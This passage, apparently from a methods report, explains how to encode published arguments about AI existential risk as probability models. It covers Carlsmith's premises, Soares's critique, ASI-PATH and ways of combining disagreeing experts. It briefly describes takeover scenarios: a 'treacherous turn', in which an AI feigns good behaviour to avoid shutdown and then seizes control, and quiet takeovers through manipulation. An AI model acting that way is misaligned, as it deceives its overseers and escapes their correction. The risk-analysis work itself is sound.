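| The first doesn't make the second less likely | 0.26 to 0.40 |
| They are independent | 0.26 |
| The 0.40 assumes that the first is true | 0.26 |
| The second can't happen without the first | 0.40 |

Two of the rows give exactly 0.26, but they describe different situations. If the claims are independent, the second has a 40 per cent chance of being true whether or not the first is. If the 0.40 assumes that the first claim is true, the text gives no probability for the second when the first is false, so the second's marginal probability could be anything from 0.26 to 0.61.

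These are the figures Carlsmith gives for his fourth and fifth premises. Each is conditional on the earlier premises, so he can multiply the figures without assuming independence. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) again leaves out these conditions. If Carlsmith's six percentages were unconditional, the probability that all six premises are true could be anything from 0 to 40 per cent.

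The range of possible joint probabilities is narrower when every claim is very likely. Six claims at 0.95 each have a joint probability between 0.70 and 0.95. An encoder can often leave out the dependencies in such cases, but most claims about advanced AI are far less certain.

### Two worldviews

Suppose an author is evenly split between two views of AI. Each of six premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true on one view and a 10 per cent chance on the other. The premises are independent within each view. She would give any single premise a 50 per cent chance. Multiplying her six estimates gives 0.5⁶, or about 0.016.

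The correct calculation multiplies within each view first and then averages:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ = 0.266

The right answer is 17 times the wrong one. Going through the premises in order shows where the difference comes from:

| Premise | Probability, given that the earlier premises are true | Running product | Running product if every premise stays at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
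| 2 | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

If the first premise comes true, the author should raise her confidence in the pessimistic view from 50 to 90 per cent. If the second also comes true, her confidence should rise to nearly 99 per cent, so the remaining premises add little further doubt.

The error shrinks quickly when the views are closer together. With 0.7 and 0.3 in place of 0.9 and 0.1, the correct answer is 0.059, almost four times 0.016. With 0.6 and 0.4, it is only 0.025. Encoding a text therefore requires knowing how far apart the author's competing views are, but authors rarely state this.

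### The multiple-stage fallacy

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply many steps regularly make this mistake and some related ones. He calls it the multiple-stage fallacy. Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes the charge in full, because Yudkowsky had used Kaufman's own estimate of whether cryonics would work for him as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. (Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later.) The charge has these parts:

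1. People multiply unconditional probabilities when they need conditional ones. Even those who know the rule don't change their minds enough when they merely imagine that the earlier stages have come true.
2. They overlook other routes to the same outcome.
3. They tend to give middling probabilities, so adding stages can drive any total towards zero. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add more.

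Yudkowsky's other example was an article by the election forecaster Nate Silver about six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination in 2016. Even odds at each stage give an overall chance of 1.6 per cent, but Trump won. Silver later wrote that 2 or 5 per cent had been too low and that 10 or 15 would have been "entirely appropriate", according to a MetaFilter discussion, *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016). Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reports that he said the early forecasts weren't based on a statistical model. So he thought he had done too little modelling, which gives little reason to avoid breaking a forecast into steps. We also can't tell from a single upset whether 2 per cent was unreasonable when he gave it.

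Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He puts the risk by 2070 above 77 per cent. Carlsmith replied in the same document.

Carlsmith and Kaufman both multiply conditional probabilities, so neither makes the simplest error in the charge, which is to multiply unconditional ones. Carlsmith states the conditions on every premise after the first, and Kaufman explained his in a footnote.

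People may not update enough when they estimate conditional probabilities. Soares argues that if the first surprising stages come true, some underlying force is probably driving all of them, so the later conditional probabilities should become very high. They rise in this way in the example with two worldviews. Kaufman concedes that it is hard to imagine having learned such things, and that this is a reason to take his estimates less seriously. Carlsmith also agrees with Soares's general point. He had been thinking of revising his 40 per cent for premise 5, because worlds with a trillion dollars of damage from misaligned AI and worlds where humanity loses power may be more closely connected than that figure implies. Raising it to 60 per cent would increase his total from 5.1 to 7.7 per cent.

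That wouldn't bring Carlsmith close to Soares, who quickly assigned 85, 100, 90, 95, 95 and 100 per cent to the six premises, for a total of about 69 per cent. Soares's products for the first three premises and for the last three are each 3.7 times Carlsmith's. If Carlsmith kept his first three figures and accepted Soares's last three, he would get 19 per cent. Stronger correlation in the later stages can therefore explain at most about half of the gap, measured as a ratio. Soares is also more pessimistic about when AI will arrive and how hard alignment will be.

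Soares says that middling answers push a six-step argument towards 1 in 64 and a three-step argument towards 1 in 8. Carlsmith's 5 per cent lies between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of steps. The geometric mean of Carlsmith's six percentages is 61 per cent. If he had given answers of that size however he divided the argument, his three-premise version would have produced about 23 per cent (0.61 cubed), but it produced 4.6 per cent. This is only weak evidence against the charge, because Carlsmith had the six-step answer in mind and was trying to be consistent. Soares did not try to make his own totals match. His fell from 77 per cent with three premises to 69 per cent with six, and he took this as a sign that he had partly committed the fallacy himself.

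Carlsmith's main defence is that some arguments do need many things to be true. His example is a prediction that you will be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, shortly after you win the lottery. He thinks an argument for AI catastrophe needs at least about three separate claims: that AI arrives, that alignment is a real problem, and that people fail to solve it.

The objection about other routes to catastrophe is the easiest to handle in a model, because the encoder can add those routes. Carlsmith calls his total a lower bound. His figures imply that in 13 per cent of futures, APS systems are feasible but nobody has strong incentives to build them. This route adds about half a percentage point if we use the 15 per cent derived earlier for the alignment premise in those futures and his figures for the last three premises. In another 31 per cent of futures, there are strong incentives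 but alignment isn't very difficult. If people still caused a catastrophe through carelessness in 5 per cent of those, that would add 1.6 points. Carlsmith told Soares that he didn't think such scenarios came close to making up half of the total risk, since almost any story of catastrophe involves most of his premises.

Soares also objects that survival may need several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent give humanity a 22.5 per cent chance of survival. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without all three. If they had a 30 per cent chance of surviving when at least one condition fails, the overall chance would rise to about 46 per cent. Soares's example therefore treats survival as impossible unless every listed condition holds, which is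 the same flaw that he and Yudkowsky find in arguments for catastrophe.

*disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing alternatives can also produce the opposite error, making an outcome look too likely when correlations are left out. If six routes to a disaster each have a 10 per cent chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 47 per cent. But if all six depend on the same hidden condition, it could be as low as 10 per cent. Leaving out a correlation between necessary steps makes the outcome look too unlikely.

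Nobody in this debate has much evidence about how well the method works in general. Kaufman points out that businesses routinely estimate how many customers will buy something by multiplying the rates for each step, and that this works better than guessing the overall rate. But businesses have data on those steps, and forecasters of AI catastrophe don't. He also admits that an early version of his cryonics model had so many categories for "other" problems that they alone gave a 75 per cent chance of failure.

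The debate changes little in the first version of the model if the encoder wants to be faithful to Carlsmith. That version should contain the conditional probabilities he stated. Any correction for the fallacy should go in a second version, labeled with the name of whoever makes it.

### Filling in the rest of the table

Adding dependencies to a network requires more numbers, because each yes-or-no parent doubles the rows in a variable's table. A variable with ten such parents has 1,024 rows, and a text might give the numbers for five of them.

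Sometimes the encoder can avoid the blank rows. Carlsmith's argument fits into a single variable with seven values, one for each premise that could be the first to be false and one for the case where all six are true. His six figures determine all seven probabilities, so the encoder doesn't have to invent any. But this model can't represent a world where an earlier premise is false and a later one is true, so it can't include the extra routes to catastrophe.

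An encoder that needs the full table can use maximum entropy, which picks the most spread-out distribution that fits the stated numbers. Given only probabilities of 0.65 and 0.40 for two claims, it treats them as independent and returns 0.26 for both being true. It fills a blank row with 0.5. But if an encoder filled all the blank rows for Carlsmith's six premises this way, premise 6 would have a marginal probability of 52 per cent. The model would give existential catastrophe a 50 per cent probability in every future where one of the first five premises is false, including those where nobody can build the systems. Maximum entropy assumes that the stated numbers contain everything the author knows, but authors leave out what seems too obvious to write down. The encoder has to add this missing knowledge, including the fact that disempowerment can't be a catastrophe if it never happens.

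Noisy-OR suits an effect with several separate causes. Each cause that is present has its own chance of producing the effect, and the effect fails to occur only if every cause fails. Suppose hackers, a badly specified goal and an operator's mistake would each lead to a major accident with probability 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With all three present, the probability is

1 − (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.496

With noisy-OR, the encoder needs one number per cause and usually one more for causes outside the model, which makes 11 numbers for ten causes. The method assumes that the causes work separately and that none blocks or depends on another. It would be wrong for Pilditch's network, where a misaligned AGI needs a motive, an opportunity and the means together. A related method, noisy-AND, handles conditions that are all necessary.

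A copula joins separate probabilities into a joint distribution with a chosen strength of dependence. The common Gaussian version gives each claim a hidden score that follows a bell curve, and the claim is true if its score falls on one side of a threshold. The encoder sets the thresholds to match the stated probabilities and then correlates the scores. If two claims have probabilities of 0.65 and 0.40, a correlation of 0.5 between their scores gives a 0.33 probability that both are true. Copulas leave the author's figures unchanged, but the encoder must choose the strength of the dependence and the shape of the joint distribution.

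The encoder can also add a common cause, such as the author's worldview in the earlier example. One number for the worldview and two for each of six premises make 13, compared with 63 for the full set of tables. This assumes that the premises are independent once the added variable is settled. Six claims at even odds show how much these choices matter:

| How the encoder joins six claims, each at 0.5 | Probability that all six are true |
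|---|---|
| Independence, which is also the maximum entropy answer | 1.6% |
| Gaussian copula, correlation of 0.5 | 14% |
| Two worldviews, at 0.9 and 0.1 | 27% |
| Gaussian copula in which each pair of claims is as closely linked as in the worldview model | 30% |
| All six always true or false together | 50% |

Naming a common cause lets readers argue about it. In his reply to Soares, Carlsmith recommends making the cause a premise of its own. If Trump's chances at every stage depended on whether he was a good campaigner, a forecaster should estimate the probability of that directly, and also allow for worlds where he wins without being one. For AI risk, Carlsmith's main candidates are a fast takeoff, a civilisation that is generally bad at handling problems, and Yudkowsky being right about AI in general. He thinks the last works best for linking when AI arrives to how difficult alignment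 is, because he sees little direct connection between the two.

### A race between catastrophe and alignment

The timing of events can also make one claim depend on another. The forum essay "The Race to the End of Humanity", an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, adds timing to a model based on Carlsmith's. The model includes catastrophe from out-of-control AI, a complete solution to alignment, and disasters with other causes, such as nuclear war. Whichever happens first prevents the others. The probabilities and dates come from a survey of the AI risk community that the essay's author, who builds models in health economics, ran in 2022.

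The risk from out-of-control AI is 9.8 per cent in the version without time and 6.7 per cent in the race between catastrophe and alignment. Both versions use the survey's average probability for each step, so the difference comes from timing. The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, and the median for alignment was 2060. In a model that used only the medians, alignment would always arrive too late. The race instead draws dates at random from the survey's answers in each of thousands of runs, and alignment comes first in some of them.

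A simple calculation shows that this mechanism is strong enough. It uses median dates of 2055 for catastrophe and 2060 for alignment, assumes both dates follow bell curves, and leaves out the other disasters. The 9.8 per cent then counts only when catastrophe comes first.

| Standard deviation of each date | Risk if the dates are independent | Risk if they have a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
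| 0 years | 9.8% | 9.8% |
| 5 years | 7.5% | 9.2% |
| 10 years | 6.3% | 7.7% |
| 15 years | 5.8% | 6.9% |

If the dates are independent, a spread of seven or eight years is enough to produce the essay's result. But the dates are probably correlated, because someone who expects AI to develop slowly is likely to expect both catastrophe and alignment later. Drawing each date separately would therefore overstate how often alignment comes first. The survey gives some indication of the size of this effect. About 20 per cent of the answers put alignment strictly before catastrophe. If each run used both dates from the same person, alignment would come first at that rate and the risk would be about 7.8 per cent, before counting other disasters.

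Those other disasters also make the result look better than it is. The author notes that a lot of the probability removed from out-of-control AI moves to outcomes such as nuclear war or a permanent totalitarian government, so humanity is no safer in those runs. The author doesn't claim that the model is better than Carlsmith's for every purpose, and acknowledges that alignment may not arrive as a single event.

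Adding the race may also count progress on alignment twice. People who estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe have probably considered that researchers might solve the problem in time. If the survey's respondents did so, their 9.8 per cent already includes some of the reduction that the race applies again. The essay tries to avoid this by separating worlds where alignment is trivially easy from worlds where it takes work, but respondents may not have made that distinction. Carlsmith did allow for progress, since the decades left for research are one of his reasons for giving premise 3 only 40 per cent. Before adding the race to his figures, an encoder would need his estimate for premise 3 on the assumption that research stops, which he doesn't give.

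## Putting disagreeing experts into one model

Carlsmith's report gives one person's probabilities, and anyone who has to act on the risk will want to know what other experts think. One way to include them is to ask each expert for probabilities for Carlsmith's premises and combine the answers. This works well if the experts disagree only about the numbers. But they may also disagree about which variables the model needs or what a term means, and then a shared model can misrepresent some of their views.

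### Numbers, structure and meaning

Carlsmith gives 40 per cent to his fifth premise, that power-seeking AI goes on to disempower humanity, and Soares gives it 95 per cent. A model can easily represent this kind of disagreement by storing both figures. Replacing Carlsmith's figure with Soares's raises the overall probability from 5.1 to 12.2 per cent.

Disagreements about structure are harder to put into one model. A comment on *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, an article about a later model from the MTAIR project, describes a workshop that discussed quiet takeovers. In these scenarios, AI systems gain power through manipulation and economic pressure. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires more than $1 trillion of damage, which didn't seem to fit some of the scenarios naturally. Someone who expects a quiet takeover would have to give that premise a low probability, so her overall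 probability of catastrophe would be low in the model even if she thinks one is likely.

The workshop also discussed terms that researchers use differently. According to the same comment, Kokotajlo has argued that APS systems will probably arrive before transformative AI and maybe even before AGI, while the researcher Matthew Barnett expects AGI to come first. An encoder who used Barnett's AGI date for APS systems would place their arrival earlier than he expects.

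Some disagreements can't be traced to any variable in the model. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters agreed with domain experts on many quantitative questions about future AI, but the two groups still disagreed about the risk it poses. The MTAIR members suspect that many superforecasters distrust abstract arguments with many steps, because these are often wrong in ways nobody expected.

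### Bostrom and Goertzel in ASI-PATH

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, turned a published dispute into numbers. Nick Bostrom had argued in his book *Superintelligence* that a very capable AI could easily be catastrophic, and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had criticised parts of the argument in two papers. To compare them, Baum and colleagues used ASI-PATH, a fault tree, which traces a disaster back to the failures that would have to combine to cause it. The tree multiplies six probabilities, and three of them correspond to points on which Bostrom and Goertzel disagree:

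- **Whether people can tell what an AI values.** Bostrom warns of a "treacherous turn", in which a weak AI behaves well because people would otherwise shut it down, and takes over once it is strong enough. Goertzel thinks that an AI below human level couldn't keep up such a web of lies and would give itself away first. Baum and colleagues call this the "sordid stumble".
- **Whether people can give an AI good values.** Bostrom thinks this is very difficult, and that it would be easier to build an AI that only wants to count grains of sand. Goertzel thinks human values are harder to learn than most concepts, but not extraordinarily hard.
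- **Whether an AI with bad values would acquire better ones.** Bostrom expects it to protect its goals, since a future self with other goals wouldn't pursue the present ones. Goertzel suggests that superintelligent minds may converge on universal values such as joy, growth and choice.

Baum and colleagues then chose a probability for each position, and a weight for how convincing they found it themselves.

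| What has to go wrong | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weights (Bostrom, Goertzel) | Weighted probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3: people fail to contain the AI | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.51 |
| P4: people fail to give it safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.55 |
| P5: it fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.905 |

Multiplying the figures in the last column gives a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe. Bostrom's figures alone give 51 per cent, Goertzel's alone give 10 per cent, and equal weights give 26 per cent.

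Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied a number, so these figures are not their own estimates. Baum and colleagues tried to be faithful to both, but they chose the values with little effort, mainly for illustration, and warn that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. They also set the other three probabilities in the tree to 1 without justification. One of these is the chance that somebody creates an AI that repeatedly improves itself, which they think is far below 1, so 25 per cent is probably too high. The weights also assume that either Bostrom or Goertzel is right on each question, when both could be wrong.

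Some of the results depend more on how the dispute was encoded than on the dispute itself. Baum and colleagues put P3 only ten points higher for Bostrom than for Goertzel, reasoning that judging an AI's values is just one part of containing it. The treacherous turn therefore has little effect on the model's total. Reversing the weights on P3, so that Bostrom gets 0.9, raises the total only from 25 to 29 per cent. A reader who considers deception the central danger would have to object to the ten-point gap rather than the weights.

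The definition of P3 is also reversed. Baum and colleagues define it as the probability that people *do* contain the AI, but they use it as the probability that containment fails. They multiply it into the risk, write that it is lower when an AI's values are easier to evaluate, and head their estimates "containment fails". If someone encoding the model trusted the definition and subtracted each P3 from 1, Bostrom would appear more hopeful about containment than Goertzel, and his total would fall from 51 to 34 per cent. The combined total would fall only from 25 to 24 per cent, so someone checking that figure alone would probably miss the mistake.

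The tree also leaves out one implication of Goertzel's idea about universal values. Baum and colleagues observe that if AI systems drift towards universal values, one that starts with good values could drift away from them. But the tree requires people to fail at P4 before a catastrophe can happen, so in the model this drift can only help. Representing harmful drift would take a new branch, because no value of P5 can account for it.

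Even with rough numbers, the model helps explain why the two men recommend different precautions. Bostrom favours keeping an AI project strictly isolated, while Goertzel thinks that contact with people would help an AI learn good values. Isolation should lower P3 but may raise P4. If it halves P3, the risk falls on Bostrom's figures whatever happens to P4, which is already 0.90 and can't rise much. On Goertzel's figures, the same halving is cancelled out if P4 doubles from 0.40 to 0.80. Baum and colleagues didn't estimate how much isolation would change either probability, but their model shows that Bostrom and Goertzel would need to find this out.

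### Three ways to combine experts

Equal weights give 26 per cent, whereas the average of Bostrom's 51 per cent and Goertzel's 10 per cent is 31. An invented two-step example helps show why they differ. In the example, developers deploy a misaligned AI system, and people then lose control of it.

| Expert | Developers deploy it | People lose control, given that | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
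| Boris | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Clara | no answer | no answer | 0.30 |

Clara rejects the model. She expects people to gradually hand control to systems that do what they are told, so the two questions don't describe the danger she has in mind.

Averaging Ana's and Boris's answers within each step and then multiplying gives 0.50 × 0.30 = 0.15. Averaging their totals gives 0.21. The difference comes from a general rule:

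E[*xy*] = E[*x*] E[*y*] + cov(*x*, *y*)

E stands for the average, and the covariance, cov, measures how much the answers to two questions rise and fall together. Ana gave the higher answer to both questions, so the covariance is positive, at 0.06, and 0.21 = 0.15 + 0.06. Averaging within steps leaves out the covariance, which amounts to assuming that someone who shares Ana's view of the first step is no more likely to share her view of the second. Bostrom's figures are likewise higher than Goertzel's on all three questions. But averaging within steps lets a modeller side with Goertzel on one question and with Bostrom on another, as Baum and colleagues did.

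Another method averages the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Ana's total has odds of 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.667, and Boris's has odds of 0.02 / 0.98 = 0.0204. Averaging the logarithms of the odds amounts to taking the geometric mean of the odds, which for two numbers is the square root of their product. This gives odds of 0.117, or a probability of about 10 per cent.

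| Method | Ana and Boris | With Clara |
|---|---|---|
| Average within each step, then multiply | 15% | 15%, because she has no answers to add |
| Average the totals | 21% | 24% |
| Average the log odds of the totals | 10% | 15% |
| Keep separate models | 40% and 2% | 40%, 2% and 30% |

An advantage of averaging log odds is that if new evidence multiplies every expert's odds by the same factor, the result is the same whether they update before or after their answers are combined. If the evidence tripled Ana's and Boris's odds, their combined forecast would be 26 per cent either way. With ordinary averaging, it would be 36 per cent if they updated first and 44 per cent if their answers were combined first. But averaging log odds is very sensitive to extreme answers. If a third expert put the risk at one in a million, the ordinary average of the three totals would be 14 per cent, while averaging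 the log odds would give about 0.2 per cent.

The methods also treat Clara differently. Averaging within steps leaves her out. Pressing her for answers might be worse, because she could honestly say 0.30 and 0.20, which multiply to 6 per cent, a fifth of the risk she believes in. Either way of averaging the totals includes her 30 per cent but loses her reasons for it. Only a separate model can represent how she thinks a catastrophe would happen.

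### The reviewers of Carlsmith's report

The MTAIR members encountered real people like Clara when they modelled Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, the program they had used for their earlier map. They hoped a model would help people on opposite sides talk to each other. They cite a long dispute over decommissioning oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where they say a model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan.

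They describe the argument as seven conditions, although the model has six inputs, one for each of Carlsmith's premises. Some of the wording has also changed. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires deployed systems to actually seek power in ways that do enormous damage. The new list requires people to build and deploy misaligned systems that are *capable* of causing a large global catastrophe. A system can be capable of this without ever doing it, so the new wording is easier to satisfy. The reviewers answered Carlsmith's questions, so their estimates may not be comparable with those of a user who answers the reworded ones.

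Open Philanthropy asked researchers to review Carlsmith's report and give their own probabilities. The model calculates a total for each reviewer. The median is 9.15 per cent, but the individual totals vary very widely. A few entries are blank because the reviewers were reluctant to accept how Carlsmith divided up the problem. The median leaves out these blanks, so it describes only the reviewers who were willing to work within his premises. It would be a biased summary of the whole group if those who objected tended to see more risk, or less, than the others.

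The model can also replace each input with a second-order distribution, a distribution over probabilities, to show how much the reviewers' answers vary. For each premise, it converts the answers to log odds and fits a bell curve to them. The fitted answers are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1 on whether APS systems will be feasible by the deadline, but most are close to 1 on whether a takeover would be an existential catastrophe.

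To get a distribution for the total risk, the model repeatedly draws a value from each of the six curves and multiplies them. Half of the totals are below 1 per cent, and a tenth are above about 15 per cent. The MTAIR members interpret this as a 50 per cent chance that an expert would put the risk below 1 per cent. That is hard to reconcile with the actual reviewers, whose median was 9.15 per cent. The model draws each answer independently, so most of its simulated experts mix optimistic and pessimistic answers from different reviewers. With six draws, nearly all of them get at least one low answer, which is enough to make the product small.

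### Why uncertainty seems to lower the risk

Adding uncertainty to the inputs lowers the median risk even when it barely changes the mean. When the MTAIR members started from Carlsmith's figures and gradually widened the distributions, the median fell from 5 per cent to about 0.75 per cent, while the mean hardly moved. This drop doesn't seem to mean that people are safer, since it came only from being less certain about the inputs.

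Suppose a catastrophe requires two steps, each with a probability of 0.5. The risk is 0.25. Now suppose instead that each step's probability is either 0.9 or 0.1, with equal chances, and that the two probabilities are independent. The four possible combinations are equally likely and give risks of 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The mean is still 0.25, but the median is 0.09.

The effect reverses if *survival* requires two steps with the same probabilities. The risk is then 0.19, 0.91, 0.91 or 0.99. The extra uncertainty leaves the mean at 0.75 but raises the median from 0.75 to 0.91. So the same uncertainty can make the world seem safer or more dangerous, depending on whether the encoder lists what must go wrong or what must go right. The mean doesn't have this problem, and the MTAIR members recommend it for making decisions. The spread still gives some idea of how much a person's estimate might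 change with new information.

### Forty-two answers to a survey

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates used the same effect to argue that AI is probably less dangerous than most people who study the risk believe. Bates, who has a background in health economics, surveyed 42 people interested in existential risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. Bates based the questions on Carlsmith's premises but assumed that someone had invented AGI, dropped the 2070 deadline and asked separately whether people would deliberately direct an AGI to do something catastrophic.

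In the survey, one question accounts for most of the gap between the whole group's total and that of the self-described experts. Asked how likely a misbehaving AGI would be to go on to disempower humanity, the whole group gave an average of 57 per cent and the self-described experts gave 76. Their averages on the other questions were much closer.

Bates then used a method that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord had applied to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. A program picks one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplies the answers to get a simulated risk. Bates ran it 5,000 times. About 51 per cent of the simulated risks were below 3 per cent, and the headline estimate was 1.6 per cent.

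Depending on how someone combines them, the same 42 sets of answers give very different results. Some of these figures come from Bates's replies to readers of the forum version of *Dissolving AI Risk*:

| Method | Risk |
|---|---|
| Random combinations of answers, log odds averaged | 1.6% |
| Each respondent's own six answers multiplied, log odds averaged | 2.3% |
| Median of the random combinations | just under 3% |
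| Mean of the random combinations | 9.65% |
| Log odds averaged within each step, then multiplied | 18.7% |
| Respondents' direct answers about the total risk, log odds averaged | 23.2% |

The 23.2 and 2.3 per cent figures use the same averaging method and differ only in whether respondents stated their totals or someone calculated them from their steps. The tenfold gap suggests that many respondents didn't believe what their own steps implied. Bates considered the answers consistent because the last two rows are similar, but comparing 23.2 with 2.3 per cent is a better test. Bates also acknowledged that almost all respondents thought the risk was above 1.6 per cent, so that figure describes the group's beliefs poorly.

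Readers mostly objected to the use of log odds for the headline estimate. One pointed out that the risk was above 35 per cent in 7.6 per cent of the simulations. If each simulation is a possible world, these worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7 per cent, to the overall risk, so it can't be as low as 1.6 per cent. Another gave the example of a bet whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1 or 49 per cent. The overall chance is 25 per cent, so the bet is worth taking if a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20. Averaging the log odds gives 9 per cent, which would lead someone to refuse the bet.

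These objections seem right if the numbers represent ways the world might be. Averaging log odds makes more sense for combining forecasts from people with similar knowledge. One reader thought there were decent theoretical and empirical arguments for this, though others, including the philosopher Toby Ord, had disputed them. The survey answers began as forecasts, but Bates interpreted the simulated totals as possible worlds. One critic therefore suggested averaging log odds to combine the experts' answers on each step, then taking the ordinary mean of the resulting distribution over possible risks.

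The comparison with aliens fails for a similar reason. If a coin toss decided whether there were 10 billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be 5 billion, but there would still be a 50 per cent chance of seeing no aliens. The distribution matters here because the question is whether any aliens exist. If a coin toss decided whether the risk from AI was 3 or 33 per cent, the risk before the toss would be 18 per cent.

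A few low answers also had a large effect. When a reader asked about outliers, Bates removed the lowest tenth of the answers to each question, and the headline estimate rose from 1.6 to about 7 per cent. A single answer of zero would have made the geometric mean of the odds zero, so Bates changed answers of 0 to 1 per cent and answers of 100 to 99 per cent. As a result, a respondent who wrote 99.9 appeared more certain than one who wrote 100.

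Bates cared more about the distribution than about the headline figure. To explain why, Bates imagines a house with a 10 per cent annual risk of fire. Its owner learns that houses in the area wired by a bad electrician have a 50 per cent risk, while the others have a 1 per cent risk. She should find out who did her wiring before deciding whether to sell or do nothing. Bates argues that funders should likewise spend more on finding out whether the risk from AI is high or low.

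This is good advice if research can reduce the uncertainty, but the survey can't show whether it can. One reader compared two people who both answer 50 per cent. One thinks the outcome depends on something like a future coin toss. The other thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly impossible and doesn't know which. Only the second person would learn much from research, but Bates's method treats their answers identically.

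Bates acknowledged two further weaknesses. The method fails if answers to different questions are correlated, and the survey's wording was ambiguous enough that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant. The simulation therefore counts some differences in definition as uncertainty about the world. Open Philanthropy (2023) still gave the essay a $25,000 third prize in a contest for work that might change its views on AI.

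### Keeping the models apart

Several of Bates's critics thought the choice of model mattered more than the averaging. One warned that surveying people about Carlsmith's premises invites the multiple-stage fallacy, and expected that a similar survey about what must go *right* would produce risk estimates that were much too high. The critic suggested using several models with different structures and averaging their risk estimates, weighted by how much people trust each model.

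The invented experts show what this would achieve. With equal weights, Ana, Boris and Clara put the risk at 24 per cent. Suppose they learn that nobody will ever deploy a misaligned system. The risk in Ana's and Boris's model falls to zero, but Clara's stays at 30 per cent, because her catastrophe never depended on misalignment. The combined risk is then 10 per cent. A single shared model without Clara would wrongly show that the danger had passed. (Strictly, the weights should change too, since Ana thought such a deployment 80 per cent likely and the news counts against her.)

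The Analytica model combines disagreeing views to a small extent. Besides Carlsmith's premises, it includes what its builders call outside views, which judge the risk by comparison with similar cases rather than by following the steps of a particular argument. Some of these comparisons raise the estimate. For example, humans displaced other species, and a more intelligent AI might displace humans. Others lower the estimate, such as the poor record of past predictions about catastrophe and new technology. The user rates how strongly these considerations point to catastrophe and chooses how much weight to give them relative to Carlsmith's argument. If his argument gave 9 per cent and the outside views gave 1 per cent, an ordinary weighted average would be 7 per cent with three times as much weight on his argument, and 5 per cent with equal weights. Participants in the workshop preferred equal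 weights, which gave outside views more weight than the model's default.

This lets the model include the superforecasters' general distrust of long arguments, but it may count some doubts twice. A reviewer who gave Carlsmith's premises low probabilities because such arguments often fail has already accounted for that distrust, so her figures would need no further adjustment. Figures from a reviewer who considered only the individual steps might need a large one.

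The MTAIR members proposed adding a model in which survival requires several things to go right, and a version of Carlsmith's argument with fewer steps, but had built neither when they published the article. Bates had looked for other models that set out their steps with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's and ten reviews that used his structure. Bates told the critics that if they believed in many separate routes to catastrophe, they should publish a model of them. Another commenter replied that this is very difficult because the routes overlap.

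## Filling the gaps by asking people

A model with many routes to catastrophe needs many probabilities, few of which appear in published arguments. Even Carlsmith's report leaves most of the tables for his premises blank, because readers can follow the argument without those figures. An encoder has to ask people for them. In structured elicitation, several experts answer the same precisely worded questions, under rules meant to limit overconfidence and the influence of whoever talks most.

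A single missing number can matter a lot, as in a training problem that Nicholson, Korb and colleagues (2020) use in *BARD*. Sam, an Olympic swimmer, tests positive twice for performance-enhancing drugs. The problem implies that 1 per cent of swimmers cheat, and states that the test flags 2 per cent of clean athletes and misses 5 per cent of cheats. If the two tests err independently, the probability that Sam cheated is 96 per cent. Her doctor then confirms that she was taking an approved medicine that can trigger a positive result, but the problem omits how often this happens.

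| Chance that the medicine makes a clean athlete test positive | Probability that Sam cheated |
|---|---|
| 5% | 78% |
| 10% | 48% |
| 50% | 4% |

The published solution gives 49 per cent, so whoever built it probably assumed a figure of about 10. But the rules ban an athlete only if the probability of cheating is at least 98 per cent, so Sam would avoid a ban under any of these figures. Because expert time is expensive, an encoder should check which gaps could change the answer before asking anyone to fill them.

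### Weighting experts by their record

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a protocol known as the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who do well on a test. It works like this:

1. Analysts write calibration questions, often about ten, in the experts' own field. The analysts know the answers or soon will, and the experts don't.
2. For each calibration question and each real one, every expert gives three values. The truth should have a 5 per cent chance of falling below the lowest, a 50 per cent chance of falling below the middle one and a 95 per cent chance of falling below the highest.
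3. Each expert gets a calibration score, which measures how well these percentages match the true answers, and an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges.
4. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.
5. The analysts average the experts' distributions for the real questions using these weights.

The three values create four intervals, which should contain 5, 45, 45 and 5 per cent of the true answers. Writing *p* for these expected shares, *s* for the actual shares and *N* for the number of questions, the mismatch is

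D = 2N × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*)

The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. (It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) Here are three invented experts who each answered 20 calibration questions:

| Expert | True answers in each of the four intervals | Inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
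|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 8, 9, 2 | 17 of 20 | 0.83 |
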